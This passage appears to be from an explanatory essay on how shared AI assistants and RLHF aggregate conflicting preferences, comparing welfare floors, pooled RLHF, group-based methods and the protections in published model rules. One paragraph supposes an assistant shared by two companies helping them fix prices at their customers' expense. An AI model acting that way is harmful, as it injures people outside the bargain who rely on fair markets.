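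Suppose Ada, Bo and Cy share an assistant that handles two kinds of request equally often. In the first kind, one option is worth 4 more than the other to Ada and to Bo, and 4 less to Cy. In the second kind, one option is worth 2 less to Ada and to Bo, and 3 more to Cy. The table gives each person's expected gain over random choices, added up over one request of each kind:

| Rule | Ada and Bo each get | Cy gets | Total |
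|---|---|---|---|
| Largest total, no floor | 3.00 | −3.50 | 2.50 |
| Random dictatorship, equal odds | 1.00 | −1.17 | 0.83 |
| Floor at random dictatorship | 1.44 | −1.17 | 1.72 |
| Floor at a loss of 20% of one's best possible gain | 1.13 | −0.70 | 1.57 |
| Floor at random choices | 0.50 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Best result for the worst-off person | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

Without a floor, the assistant always sides with Ada and Bo. With a floor at what random choices would give each person, it always sides with Cy on the second kind of request, and it sides with Ada and Bo on the first kind 87.5% of the time. The floor has the same effect as counting Cy's welfare twice. No policy can guarantee all three people more than 0.25.

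An equal share of control leaves Cy worse off than random choices would, because Ada and Bo use their shares against him. Pooled RLHF has a similar weakness. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, in their model, pooled RLHF has the same average effect as following a randomly picked labeller's choice on each request. If everyone labels equally often and consistently, this amounts to random dictatorship with equal odds.

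Wojtowicz and colleagues applied these rules to preferences they had estimated from real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language-model answers. Maximizing total welfare, pooled RLHF and random dictatorship each left some of the 2,387 people in the language-model dataset worse off than a random model would have. A floor on each person's welfare prevented this, but average welfare fell as the floor rose. Most of the loss came from protecting a few people whose protection lowered welfare most for everyone else. The calculation described each answer by 15 features, so a floor protects people only in the respects that those features capture.

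The floors also give people a reason to lie. Cy could raise his true gain from 0 to 0.25 by claiming that the second kind of request is worth 2.5 to him instead of 3. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) finds that, without further assumptions, any method that removes this incentive performs much worse than the best policy.

Another approach protects groups, because few people label enough answers to reveal their own preferences. MaxMin-RLHF, for example, learns a separate model of each group's preferences and trains for the group that does worst. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, found that MaxMin-RLHF performs poorly when that group is a minority. Their alternative also learns the traits that groups share, and its win rate was up to 20% higher.

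*PAFO* (2026) uses an existing model as the baseline. A new model counts as a Pareto improvement only if it lowers no group's average utility and raises at least one group's. Because the test uses averages, an update can pass even if it is much worse for some members of every group.

Keeping a new model close to the old one does not guarantee that each person does at least as well as before. Developers often limit how far training may shift the probabilities of a reference model's answers. In an example from *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025), the reference model gives answers a and b almost half the time each and answer c, which is better on average, almost never. Under the limit, training can make the model always give a or always give b, but not c, and RLHF can then pick the worse of the two. If a person values a at −1 and b at 1, a model that always gives a lowers that person's average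 value from about 0 to −1 while staying within the limit.

### What published model rules promise users

Most people reach a language model through a product that another business has built on it. Anthropic calls such a business an operator, and OpenAI calls it a developer. Both companies' published rules for their models rank these businesses' instructions above users' in most matters.

The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models lets operators restrict what Claude does for users but not turn it against them. Whatever the operator's instructions, Claude should tell users what it can't help with so they can look elsewhere, point them to emergency services when someone's life is at risk, and not deny being an AI to a user who sincerely asks. OpenAI's Model Spec also contains rules that neither developers nor users can override, including some on privacy.

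These rules prohibit certain acts but do not guarantee any level of welfare. Their closest counterpart among the baselines is "no system". A user who learns that an assistant won't help can leave and has lost only some time. This protection is much weaker if a benefits office has replaced its telephone line with the assistant, because the user then has no other way to get help.

The rules do not guarantee that users do as well as they would with an assistant of their own. For example, a shop's assistant may recommend only the shop's products, even if an independent one would find something cheaper. Publishing a rule also does not ensure that a model always follows it.

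### Objections to the floors

If each principal is guaranteed what it would get from a system of its own, principals can gain by worsening one another's alternatives. Suppose a shared system is worth a total of 100 to two nations, and separate systems would be worth 20 to each. Under the split-the-surplus rule, each gets 50. If nation 1 then rushes its own project, raising its guarantee from 20 to 25 and lowering nation 2's from 20 to 5, nation 1 gets 60 and nation 2 gets 40.

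One reply is to use the situation before the rush began as the baseline. Nation 1 still has reason to accept 50, since its fallback is only 25, so an agreement can be individually rational without rewarding the threat. But nation 1 could also hold out for 60, and no higher authority can enforce the earlier baseline. A developer that serves many users is in a better position, because it can choose a floor that no user can change, such as random choices. Critch and Russell hope instead to make joint ownership attractive enough that nations have less reason to race. Safe Pareto improvements could make a breakdown less harmful without changing who has the advantage.

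People outside the bargain get no guarantee. An assistant shared by two companies could benefit both by helping them fix prices at their customers' expense. Zhong and colleagues take the set of parties and their weights as given, and the floors of Wojtowicz and colleagues cover only people whose preferences are in the data. A developer could extend the floors to groups that supplied little or no data. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) is about guarantees for groups that may overlap, but someone has to specify those groups in advance. The developer would also have to estimate what people missing from the data want. For harms such as price-fixing, a rule against the act is probably more reliable than a floor.

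A floor at today's model preserves existing inequality. If the model is worth 0.9 to a majority and 0.3 to a minority, the floor rules out an update that changes these values to 0.8 and 0.7 because the majority would lose, even though the update is much better on average if the groups are of similar size. The floor does protect people who have come to rely on the model, including small groups that a developer might otherwise neglect.

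A cap on losses is a compromise between these aims. If no group may lose more than 15% of its current utility, the update is allowed, because the majority loses only 11%. But the cap must measure losses from a fixed date, because a group that loses 10% with each update will have lost more than half its utility after seven updates.

Whoever sets the floors gains power over everyone else's welfare. Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that developers already exercise such power when they decide who labels the answers, and that explicit floors make the choice easier to contest. If nobody sets the rule, the model may choose it. *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen 3.6 Plus on recommendations for groups whose members wanted different things. When users left the choice of rule to the model, the outcomes varied with the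 model and the preferences involved, so two groups with the same disagreement could be treated differently because they used different assistants.
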